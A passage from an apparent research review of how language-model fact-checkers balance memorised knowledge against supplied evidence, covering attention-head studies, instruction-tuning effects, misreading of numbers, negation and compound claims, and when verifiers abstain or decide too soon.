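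A bigger problem is that the fact sheet in both prompts stated the old club, so a model that repeats it may be copying the sheet rather than remembering. In the earlier claim checks, gpt-oss-20b almost never accepted the old club when it had the Wikipedia page, yet here it repeated the old club in 34 of 57 cases. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the fact sheet is an obvious possible cause. Removing the old club from the sheet would show how much of the failure comes from memory.

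The readout is also imperfect because, in a third to a half of replies, the tokens the researchers tracked did not include the first one the model wrote. This may be why neither club ranks near the top in gpt-oss-20b's failures. Walters and colleagues did not alter anything inside the models, so their results describe the failures but do not establish what caused them.

### Checking from evidence and checking from memory

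Deng and colleagues looked for signs of memory in claim checking itself, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one condition, the verifier received the evidence and was told to rely strictly on it. In the other, it received only the claim and was told to use general knowledge. For each condition, they ranked the model's neurons, its individual computing units, by how strongly they activated, and kept the top ones that together made up 90% of total activation. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%.

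Deng and colleagues treat the neurons found only in the memory condition as a trace of parametric knowledge that may compete with the evidence. The support for this interpretation is weak because the prompts differed in length and instructions as well as in the knowledge they called for, and some neurons would differ for those reasons alone. Readers also cannot easily tell whether the 73.3% overlap is high or low without a baseline, such as the overlap between two differently worded evidence prompts.

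Their second measurement followed the hidden state as they deleted the verifier's cited sentences. Let *h*(0) be the last-layer state just before the verifier answers with all the evidence present, *h*(*r*) the same state after *r* rounds of deletion, and *h*(K) the state when the verifier sees only the claim. The drift toward memory is the cosine of the angle between two movements:

Dir(*r*) = cos( *h*(*r*) − *h*(0), *h*(K) − *h*(0) )

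A value of 1 means that deletion moves the state directly toward the memory-only state, and a value of 0 means that it moves the state at right angles to that direction.

The value rose as evidence disappeared on FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID, a set of claims about COVID-19. The rise on SciFact was small, from 0.427 to 0.456, while a version of the model trained to abstain without evidence stayed at about 0.430. On Climate-FEVER, the two versions' uncertainty ranges overlapped.

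Any model should drift somewhat, because each deletion makes the prompt more like one with no evidence. The comparison with the trained version partly accounts for this. On SciFact, though, Llama-3.1-8B had dropped nearly all its correct verdicts by the fourth round, and its hidden state had still moved toward the memory-only state. Drift can evidently increase while the verifier is dropping correct verdicts, so it isn't a reliable sign that a particular verdict came from memory.

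### Heads that carry memory and heads that carry the passage

Researchers can test what causes a model's answer by changing part of the model and checking whether the answer changes. Jin and colleagues did this with two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They gave each a false sentence, such as "The capital of France is Rome", then asked for the capital. They switched off groups of components and blocked the final token's access to particular words.

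The results suggest that early feed-forward blocks add information about the words in the prompt, then the content of the question reaches the final token, and finally late attention heads retrieve an answer. When GPT-2 XL was going to give the remembered answer, hiding the false capital stated in the prompt made that answer more likely. Hiding the country's name in the same false sentence made it less likely, so the sentence was also helping the model recall the true capital.

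Jin and colleagues call the late heads that fetch a stored answer *memory heads* and those that copy from the prompt *context heads*. They located the important ones by path patching, a form of activation patching, in which researchers replace an internal value with one recorded from a different run. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, removing context heads raised the share of remembered answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

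A model's answer may come from the prompt even when it matches the model's memory. When the prompt contained one true and one false sentence about a capital, GPT-2 XL chose the correct capital 97.6% of the time, and it seemed to copy the name from the true sentence instead of recalling it. Newer models could also be copying from the text when they give answers from passages that match their memory.

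Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, repeated this kind of test on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In the base models, before instruction tuning, suppressing the five main context heads cut the rate at which the model followed a false sentence by 31 to 83 percentage points. They also added a control, suppressing random sets of five late heads, which changed the rate by three points or less on average. Suppressing the memory heads had less effect than suppressing the context heads, and in Llama the effect was no larger than that of suppressing some random sets.

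### Why steering single heads is unreliable

An attention head's effect can change with the passage. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) built ParaConflict, which pairs facts with either a single false sentence or a fluent false paragraph. For facts about capitals, they identified the four heads in Gemma-2b whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after the single sentence. After the fluent paragraph, removing two of these four reduced that probability. For one of them, the effect of removal went from +0.13 after the sentence to −0.17 after the paragraph.

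Removing more heads doesn't solve the problem. With the fluent paragraph, Gemma-2b gave the correct answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the one head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that removing an early head changes what later heads receive, so the later heads no longer do what they did when tested alone.

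They also show mathematically how one head could come to do both jobs. Their simplified two-layer model learns to recall facts and to repeat whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a word. A single head in the second layer can learn both tasks. When they conflict, the model gives the remembered answer if

exp(*C*₁) *C*₃ < exp(*C*₂) *C*₄

and otherwise copies from the text. *C*₁ and *C*₂ control how much attention the head pays to the answer in the text and to the subject of the question. *C*₃ and *C*₄ control how strongly it turns each of these into an output. Training sets these constants, and they depend partly on how many examples of each task the model sees. That fits the finding that well-known facts are often harder to override, although a real model is far more complicated.

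The steering method JuICE selects attention heads that help with every type of passage. It runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, then runs it again with scaled copies of the outputs added. When Gemma-2b was given fluent but false paragraphs, JuICE raised its average accuracy on six kinds of fact from 0.2% to 73.4%, while Jin and colleagues' method raised it to 42.4%. This is good evidence that attention heads influence whether a model answers from memory or from the passage, but it doesn't show that each head has a fixed role.

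Steering has worked less well for code. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that a Python function or operator no longer existed, then asked for code that would normally use it. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to tell whether an answer followed memory or the prompt. A probe trained on factual questions did little better than chance on code in most layers. It reached 80.65% in the best layers of the 8B model, but picking the best of many layers inflates that figure.

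The researchers then changed the hidden states in the direction the probe had identified. Using the probe trained on factual questions, they got the 8B model to switch sources in 12.6% of the code cases. Across all tasks and models, the success rate ranged from zero to 23.1%. Researchers can therefore detect a conflict in a model's hidden states without having much control over which source the model uses.

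### How a passage switches off recall

The best causal evidence about suppression comes from models that accept images. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave such models a false sentence about a celebrity, building or artwork, followed by a question that either named the subject or showed a picture of it. When asked about a building's country, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer in 2.23% of cases when the question named the building and 83.04% when it showed a picture.

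To find out why, Paraselli and colleagues examined the smaller model in each of the Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families. They first blocked attention from the name's tokens to the false sentence, which made the remembered answer much more likely. When they also restored the feed-forward outputs from the normal run, most of this effect disappeared. The false sentence must therefore act largely by weakening the recall that the feed-forward blocks carry out. With a picture, blocking attention to the sentence made little difference. They think the model takes several layers to recognise the subject of a picture, and by then recall is already under way.

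This gives some support to the idea that outdated answers survive because suppression is too weak. But Paraselli and colleagues located the effect at the subject's tokens, mainly in early and middle layers, while Walters and colleagues measured scores at the answer position in the upper layers. These could be parts of one process or two separate processes. An account that Jeripity Venkata summarises also involves both attention heads, which fail to retain what they read, and feed-forward blocks, which overwrite it with stored knowledge.

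### How training may weaken reliance on evidence

Instruction tuning trains a model on example requests and responses so that it behaves like an assistant. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that reliance on supplied text rose early in tuning and then fell, even as scores on standard tests kept improving. The fall is surprising because tuning should make a model better at using the text it receives. It occurred in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models with several common training sets.

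Goyal and colleagues attribute the decline to training examples whose passage repeats what the model already knows. Early in training, the examples that can't be answered without the passage produce large errors, so the model learns to attend to the passage. Later, it can reduce its remaining errors on the redundant examples by using memory, and its attention moves away from the passage again. The decline also occurred when they removed the overlap between the training facts and the test facts, so memorising the test answers can't explain it.

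Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that models could become worse at using supplied text after instruction tuning. In the 2024 version, they report that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on such text, and suggest that models learn to give it less weight. A shortage of supplied text can't be the whole explanation, because Goyal and colleagues saw the same decline when every training example included a passage. The two accounts are compatible if most of those passages weren't needed to produce the answer.

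A more direct test is to vary the training data. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, trained two versions each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, one with passages in the training examples and one without. Training with passages raised accuracy on a set of questions with conflicting passages by 12 to 21 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the passage received the most attention for 60.6% of generated tokens, compared with 23.6% in the version trained without passages. Adding a passage also changed the hidden states more after training with passages. Their average similarity with and without the passage was 0.55, compared with 0.83 in the other version. The experiment shows that the training data changed the models' behaviour, but not that the extra attention produced the better answers.

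The effect of tuning also depends on the passage. Pandere and colleagues measured how often their three models gave the false answer before and after instruction tuning, in per cent:

| Model | Single false sentence, before | Single false sentence, after | Fluent false passage, before | Fluent false passage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
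| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Mostly the same heads mattered before and after tuning, so tuning seems to have adjusted their strength rather than built a new mechanism. The tuned models resisted bare false statements but still accepted nearly all the fluent ones. That resistance is an improvement under the truth standard, at least for these statements, but the same caution could make a model reject a short, accurate update.

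Other models change in the opposite direction. Fouilhé and colleagues found that tuning raised the share of answers drawn from memory by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 but lowered it by 12.7 points in Qwen3. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) likewise reports that base models generally follow contradictory text at least as much as tuned ones, though Qwen3-8B is a notable exception. Neither Pandere and colleagues nor Fouilhé and colleagues used the chat format that tuned models normally receive, so the size of the change may differ in ordinary use.

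In claim checking, ordinary training can make verdicts much less dependent on evidence. Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER claims that always came with their gold evidence. Its accuracy rose by 13 points to 96.18%, but after one round of deleting evidence it still gave the original label on about 86% of claims, up from 47% before training. The model may have relied more on memory after training. Another possible reason is that the training set had no claims labelled "not enough information", so abstaining was never the correct answer.

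## Misread passages: position, length, wording and compound claims

A verifier can rely on the right passage and still reach the wrong verdict by misreading it. It may miss the decisive sentence in a long prompt, fail to recognise it when the wording is unfamiliar, overlook a "not", compare two numbers incorrectly, or check only part of the claim.

### Errors that remain after a perfect search

Replacing search results with gold evidence gives a rough idea of how common such errors are. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports this swap for two models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. One of its four test sets, ClimateCheck, pairs social media posts about the climate with abstracts of scientific papers. Accuracy rose on all four, by the following percentage points:

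| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | +16 | +14 |
| SciFact | +19 | +18 |
| ClimateCheck | +14 | +15 |
| Climate-FEVER | +20 | +22 |

The gains show that better searches would help a lot, but not how many errors would remain. Adding the gains to the accuracies the researchers report for a similar keyword search gives the 70B model an estimated accuracy with gold evidence of roughly 85% on AVeriTeC, 65% on SciFact, 66% on Climate-FEVER and 50% on ClimateCheck. The same model scored 54% on ClimateCheck from the claim alone, so the gold evidence may not have helped there.

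A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, also had trouble with ClimateCheck. It judged 38 of 55 claims correctly from the claim alone, 33 with search results and 39 with gold evidence. Better search could not fix the 16 errors that remained with gold evidence.

Not all of these are reading errors. The swap separates the search from everything after it, including answering from memory and disagreeing with a faulty label. When two Claude models reviewed 40 errors sampled from the four test sets, both classed 38% as labelling mistakes or debatable cases. They agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55), so that share is uncertain.

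The swap also removes the irrelevant passages that the search returned, so some of the gain may come from removing them rather than from adding the decisive text. On AVeriTeC, the gold evidence is the annotators' questions and answers, so people have already done part of the reading.

Pavlíček and colleagues mixed AVeriTeC's gold evidence with passages written for other claims. Their 9-billion-parameter verifier was right on 186 of 300 claims. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on only 156, mainly because it abstained far more often. Both scores are probably lower than they would be on an ordinary sample, because the researchers included extra claims with the two hardest labels, "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence".

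### Where the evidence sits in the prompt

The experiment in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* varied the position of the gold evidence and the length of the prompt:

1. The researchers joined all the gold sentences for a claim into one block.
2. They inserted the block into unrelated text, taken from Wikipedia's article on llamas, at one of eleven evenly spaced points from the very beginning to the very end.
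3. They repeated this with total lengths of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, which gave 44 combinations for each model.

The study tested five open models on three datasets: Climate-FEVER; HOVER, whose claims require facts from several Wikipedia articles; and FEVEROUS, whose evidence includes tables as well as text. The only labels were "supported" and "refuted".

Accuracy generally fell as the prompt grew and was usually lower when the evidence was in the middle of the prompt than at either end. The table gives results on FEVEROUS in per cent for three of the models. Each range runs from the worst to the best result across the four prompt lengths.

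| Model | Claim alone | Evidence alone | Evidence at the start | Halfway through | 70% through | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 82 | 69–75 | 52–63 | 51–65 | 67–76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62 | 82 | 83–84 | 71–83 | 64–83 | 79–82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 82 | 80–84 | 76–83 | 77–82 | 70–81 |

Llama-3.1-70B scored 83% at 2,048 tokens but only 64% at 8,192 when the evidence was 70% of the way through the prompt. It scores 62% with no evidence at all, so in the longer prompt the evidence added only two points. Qwen3-32B was much steadier. Its worst results on FEVEROUS came at 4,096 tokens, and it often did best at 16,384, so a longer prompt doesn't always lower accuracy.

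Overlooking the evidence can't fully explain these errors. On Climate-FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 33% and 44% when the evidence appeared 80% of the way through the input. If it had missed the evidence and answered from memory, it should have scored about 75%, as it did when given only the claim. Even guessing would give 50%, so the model must have leaned toward the label that was usually wrong. This is likely because the test didn't let it abstain. A model that takes an irrelevant page, such as one about llamas, as a sign that nothing supports the claim may answer "refuted" when it would otherwise have answered "not enough information".

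The researchers report that Qwen3-32B did better on average with evidence than without it, wherever the evidence appeared in the input. But with the evidence 80% of the way through, the model scored at most 57% on HOVER and 77% on Climate-FEVER, compared with 64% and 82% from the claim alone.

The newest models in this experiment are from the Qwen3 family, and no prompt was longer than 16,384 tokens, although many models now accept 200,000 or more. The results therefore don't show whether position matters for the strongest models of December 2026. The llama article is also an odd substitute for real search results, which are about the same subject as the claim. Real results could make the decisive sentence harder to pick out, but they would also be less out of place in the prompt.

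A simple precaution is to shuffle the passages and ask again. Pavlíček and colleagues had their 9-billion-parameter verifier read each set of passages five times in different orders and took the majority verdict. This raised correct verdicts from 186 to 196, though some of the gain may come from asking five times rather than from the shuffling.

### Different words for the same thing

Claims and evidence in ClimateCheck share few words, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.047, compared with 0.122 in Climate-FEVER. One post, in paraphrase, reads "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis", while the abstracts that could verify or refute it use formal scientific language.

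This is first a problem for the search, which returned an unrelated paper on sea-surface temperature for that post. SciFact has the same problem on a smaller scale, where a claim that a drug "inhibits" tumour growth can fail to match an abstract in which the drug "suppresses" it.

A vocabulary gap can also mislead the verifier even when the search has found the right evidence. The cross-benchmark researchers found that two leading systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition often returned "not enough information" for informal versions of scientific findings, apparently because they didn't recognise that the claim and the evidence meant the same thing. ClimateCheck's relatively small gain from gold evidence fits this explanation. The researchers also blame the large number of abstracts to search, but that can't matter once the model has the right one. They don't count how many errors came from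 vocabulary, and some cases are debatable. If an abstract reports that a protein "modulates" inflammation, it isn't obvious whether this supports the claim that the protein "regulates" it.

### Negation

If the evidence stays the same, negating a whole claim should swap the verdicts "supported" and "refuted" and leave "not enough information" unchanged. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) sets out this rule and notes that language models can break it when asked about a claim and its negation separately.

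In a claim with several parts, the effect depends on where the "not" goes. The builders of *FactKG* (2023) had to allow for this when they wrote negated claims. Adding a negation to a supported claim always made it refuted, but adding one to a refuted claim changed the label only in some positions. Suppose the passage is "Queen are a British rock group who formed in London in 1970":

| Claim | Right verdict |
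|---|---|
| Queen are a British group who formed in London | Supported |
| Queen are a British group who did not form in London | Refuted |
| Queen are a British group who formed in Sydney | Refuted |
| Queen are a British group who did not form in Sydney | Supported |
| Queen are not a British group, and they formed in Sydney | Refuted |

A verifier that skips the "not" will get the second and fourth claims wrong. One that treats "did not" as a sign of a false claim, as classifiers trained on FEVER could learn to do, will get the second right but the fourth wrong.

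Most of the evidence that models make such mistakes comes from related tasks. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. That model is old, and it had no passage to read. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports tests that added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions. The models could produce sensible alternative answers, but they often repeated their answer to the original question. A verifier that did the same would mark both of the first two claims in the table as supported, but the experiment didn't test verifiers, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

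### Numbers

*QuanTemp* (V and Anand, 2024) tests the handling of numbers more directly, using real claims that involve statistics, comparisons, intervals and dates. The best system had a macro F1 of only 58.32 out of 100, but that score reflects both search errors and reading errors. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) also criticises earlier datasets of this kind because their evidence was sometimes irrelevant or included information from after the claim was made.

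In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) isolated the reading step by giving models QuanTemp's evidence and altering the number in the claim. The first two columns of results below show the percentage of true claims each model accepted, and the other three show the percentage of false claims it rejected.

| Model | True claim, unchanged | Same number in words | Number 10% too high, in words | Random number | Minus sign added |
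|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 | 89.2 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7 | 79.8 | 83.6 | 96.7 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4 | 85.9 | 58.8 | 84.5 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4 | 93.0 | 56.8 | 78.9 | 25.5 |

Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o-mini missed many of the numbers that were 10% too high. They seem to have accepted these numbers as close enough. In one case, the claim gave $330,000 and the evidence gave $300,000, and a model's written reasoning treated the difference as minor. Writing the numbers in words can't explain the errors, since both models accepted correct numbers in words at least as often as correct numbers in digits.

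How much difference a verifier should tolerate depends on the claim. A politician who rounds $298,000 to $300,000 hasn't misled anyone. But models can also be too strict. When the researchers replaced an exact figure with a range that contained it, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for 25%, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 43.9% of the claims, although they were still true.

Aarnes and Setty (2026) found that GPT-5.4 Pro rejected just 39.2% of claims with an added minus sign. This is a less fair test because the models often read "-4%" as 4% with a stray hyphen, and a human reader might well do the same. There were also only 51 such claims.

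When Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned step by step, they wrote more before wrong answers than before right ones, with Qwen3-32B averaging 876 tokens versus 397. Aarnes and Setty call this overthinking, but harder claims would also lead to longer reasoning and more mistakes.

Claims that set a limit require a different comparison. If the claim is that a film "grossed more than $25 million" and the passage puts the total at $24.9 million, the verifier has to check whether 24.9 is greater than 25. It isn't, so the passage refutes the claim. In the 2026 study, a version of Qwen3-8B that Aarnes and Setty had trained on altered claims judged this claim supported. It apparently checked whether the two figures were about equal, which had been enough for the claims in its training.

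That model got both halves of a VitaminC pair right in only 54.45% of cases where the two passages differed by a number, compared with 84.25% for the original Qwen3-8B.

### Dates

A verifier can read every number correctly and still compare the wrong dates. Suppose a government took office in 2019 and a table gives unemployment as 5% in 2019, 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2022. Someone claims in 2022 that unemployment has fallen under this government. The table refutes the claim, because unemployment rose by one percentage point between 2019 and 2022. A verifier that started from 2020 would find a two-point fall and could wrongly judge the claim supported. It has to work out from the words "under this government" that 2019 is the right starting point.

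*TSVer* (2025) tests this kind of reading with tables of figures over time and 304 claims from 41 fact-checking organisations. Annotators marked the period each claim refers to, and *TSVer* reports that choosing a different period often changes the verdict. Because the dataset records the period as well as the verdict, researchers can tell whether a model misread the dates or made a mistake later.

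### Compound claims

Some false claims are hard to catch because their most noticeable parts are true. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a breast cancer trial open only to Japanese women with an invasive, HER2-positive tumour larger than 2 cm. The false claim is correct about the disease and tumour size but wrongly includes women of any ethnic or geographic background.

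The researchers used GPT-5-mini to build such claims from clinical trial reports, tables in scientific papers and charts:

1. The model listed five facts that the source states or shows directly.
2. It wrote three statements that each combined at least two of these facts, and three broader conclusions that each combined at least two of the statements.
3. It falsified one of the six combined statements and left the basic facts alone.
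4. It wrote a claim based on the false statement.

One of the researchers then checked the results and kept 583 of 685 claims. The researcher could see where each error was, so the check doesn't show whether a careful reader would find it without help.

A verifier had to accept a claim if the source supported all of it and reject it otherwise. For four of the models, the table shows the percentage of false claims each accepted. "Ordinary" claims come from the original datasets and usually have one obvious error, such as a changed number.

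| Model | Trial reports, ordinary | Trial reports, compound | Tables, ordinary | Tables, compound | Charts, ordinary | Charts, compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 12.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4 | 13.8 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 13.4 | 26.1 | 11.0 | 26.0 | 12.7 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 33.0 | 40.8 | 49.3 |

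All eight commercial models in the study accepted more compound claims than ordinary false ones, for all three kinds of source. Liu and colleagues infer that models take a shortcut, which they call *salient-constraint checking*, in which the model checks the most prominent part of the claim against the source and accepts the whole claim if that part is supported. Ordinary test sets can't reveal the shortcut, because in their false claims the most prominent part is usually the false one.

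The shortcut can explain only some of the results. A verifier that always used it would accept nearly every compound claim, but GPT-5.4 accepted about one in ten and even GPT-4o-mini accepted at most half. The models must usually check more than the most prominent part. A verifier that checked every part but made more mistakes on the difficult ones would also do worse on compound claims. Length is a less likely explanation because accuracy hardly changed when the researchers rewrote ordinary false claims in a longer and more formal style.

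To find out where the reading fails, Liu and colleagues gave the models a list of the basic facts, which made no consistent difference. Adding statements that combined those facts improved accuracy, and adding the broader conclusions as well nearly eliminated the errors on trial reports and tables. They conclude that the models have the facts but can't combine them.

The researchers' explanation is plausible, but the added statements nearly state the answer. For the breast cancer trial, one added statement is that only Japanese women are eligible. The trial report also gives this restriction in a single line, so a verifier that accepts the claim has overlooked a condition rather than failed to combine facts. One of the chart examples fits the explanation better. The chart shows one model well ahead of another at one noise level, and the false claim extends that lead to most of the other levels.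 A verifier has to compare the two lines across the chart to find the error.

When told to accept a claim only if the source supported every part, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected more compound claims but also more true ones. Asking it to list the parts first had the same effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to make this trade-off by default. It accepted fewer false claims about charts than Gemini 3.0 Flash did, but it also accepted only 52.6% of the true ones, compared with Gemini's 75.6%.

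## Judging whether the evidence is enough

A verifier can read every passage correctly and still misjudge whether the passages settle the claim. It may return "supported" or "refuted" when the evidence is incomplete, or abstain when the evidence is sufficient. For example, a verdict of "supported" on the Queen claim is premature if the only passage is the one about John Deacon, even though the claim is true.

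A single accuracy score doesn't show whether a verifier tends to give verdicts without enough evidence or to abstain when it has enough. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) scores these two errors separately. It treats the evidence as sufficient if the search returned the summary of the fact-check that matches the claim. This rule is easy to apply, but it also penalises a verifier that reaches a sound verdict from another article's summary.

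### What counts as sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. The answer has to be definite. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text would be sufficient if it added that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. The answer can be false, so the altered sentence that moves Queen to Sydney is sufficient evidence about where the band formed.

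For a claim, the passages are sufficient if they establish that it is true or that it is false. People disagree about how firmly they must do so. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGROUND*, use a strict logical standard, under which a set of passages Σ settles a claim φ only if

Σ ⊨ φ or Σ ⊨ ¬φ

The symbol ⊨ means that if everything on the left is true, the right-hand side must be true. Few real fact-checks meet this standard. Annotators for AVeriTeC labelled some claims refuted because they came from a satirical website, although a satirist could describe something that happened.

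Models also differ in whether they accept evidence that leaves part of a claim unconfirmed. One AVeriTeC claim names two men and says they got eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The gold evidence describes a pair who threw bacon and got eight months each, but it doesn't name them. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček and colleagues report that Qwen 3.5 9B treated the missing names as a minor gap and returned "supported", as the annotators had. Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B abstained because nothing in the evidence linked the named men to the event. The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the larger models followed it more literally.

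FEVER's labels aren't always consistent with its guidance, which is to abstain if the descriptions in the claim and the evidence could both be true, as in the Shakira example. FEVER labels the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film as refuted because a passage calls it science fiction. A film can be both, so a verifier that follows the guidance and abstains will get the label wrong.

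Human readers agree fairly well on whether evidence is insufficient but much less on why. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) had two annotators examine passages that looked relevant to a scientific claim but were not supposed to settle it. The annotators agreed on whether a passage was insufficient in 94.8% of cases, but on the kind of insufficiency in only 54.9%.

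### Deciding too soon

*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether verifiers notice when evidence is missing. The researchers removed a sentence, or an optional part of one, from the gold evidence and asked annotators whether the rest was still enough to judge the claim. For example, a sentence saying that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 1935 refutes the claim that he discovered it in 2005, but it no longer does if the date is removed. Three pre-chatbot classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) were right in 63% of cases when a date was missing, but only 21% when an adverb was missing.

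Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test on large language models, using claims that need several pieces of evidence. They took 1,625 items from four existing datasets and gave each verifier one of four sets of evidence:

- the complete set
- the complete set plus irrelevant statements
- an incomplete set, made by randomly dropping some of the required statements
- a set that doesn't settle the claim and isn't just a part of the required evidence

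The verifier had to judge whether the evidence established the claim. The test included both language models and entailment classifiers, which are smaller models trained specifically to determine whether one text follows from another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the datasets: EntailmentBank, which contains simple science facts, and WiCE, which contains claims from Wikipedia. Guessing would give 50%.

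| Verifier | EntailmentBank, complete | EntailmentBank, incomplete | WiCE, complete | WiCE, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier (NLI-xlarge) | 87.1 | 79.4 | 54.7 | 96.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 67.9 | 44.2 | 97.2 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 34.4 | 68.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4 | 26.5 | 83.2 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9 | 18.8 | 87.4 | 28.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.7 | 16.8 | 83.2 | 67.0 |

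On EntailmentBank, most of the language models accepted most of the claims whose evidence was incomplete. One claim was that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet judged it established when the only evidence was that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth, but the classifier and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. Irrelevant statements had little effect on any of the models' judgments.

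Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models fill gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge. The sunlight example fits this conclusion, since the claim is common knowledge and the evidence contains almost nothing about it. But the strict standard also makes the problem look worse than it is. The complete set of evidence for that claim includes the statement that a hemisphere of the earth is a kind of place. The test would count the evidence as incomplete without that statement, though few human readers would insist on it.

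The classifier's advantage also varies. On EntailmentBank, it was better than any of the language models at telling complete from incomplete evidence. On WiCE, it rejected nearly all the incomplete sets but also almost half of the complete ones. Averaging its two WiCE scores gives about 75%, roughly the same as Claude 3 Sonnet and slightly below GPT-4o. It was more cautious there, but no better at recognising sufficient evidence. (Cheng and colleagues also tried combining the classifiers with language models, as a remedy.)

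Passages can make a model less likely to abstain even when they don't contain the answer. Joren and colleagues gave models questions from three datasets with and without passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% without passages to 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Some of this drop is appropriate, because a passage that contains the answer removes the reason to abstain. But when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

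The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these answers to knowledge from training, and others to lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions or to passages that supplied one missing link. Under the grounding standard, all of these answers were premature, but a system that always abstained on insufficient evidence would lose them. The figures depend on sufficiency labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which agreed with human judgments on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

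Partly relevant passages are a particular problem. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) asked multiple-choice questions about which disease a drug treats, with "not enough information" as an option. A passage might say that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia when the question asked for a specific form, familial hyperlipidemia. When the passage named neither the disease nor its family, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of the questions. When it named only the family, the model abstained on 55.3%, and just 59.4% of the answers it gave were right. Most of the options came from the same family, so knowing the family did little to narrow the choice.

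The researchers then edited pages that did name the disease. In one version they replaced the disease's name with its family's name, and in the other they deleted the sentence. The models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often when given the family name than when the sentence was deleted, which is good evidence that the partial information caused the guessing. Telling the models to abstain when a page named only a broad category didn't stop the guessing. The models were small, and they were answering questions rather than judging claims. But a verifier faces the same situation when the claim is that Queen are British and the passage describes them as European.

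### The price of caution

A more cautious verifier makes fewer premature decisions, but it may also abstain when it shouldn't. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a set of Japanese and English questions with supporting documents, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained on every question whose documents contradicted each other. Many other models answered by relying on one of the documents. But Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of the questions it could have answered from the documents, the highest rate reported. The rate was 21.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.0% for Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

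Pavlíček and colleagues found the same trade-off between two sizes of one model. The table shows their results on the 300 AVeriTeC claims described earlier, with and without the gold evidence.

| | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions with gold evidence | 93 | 151 |
| Supported claims labelled correctly (of 105) | 72 | 44 |
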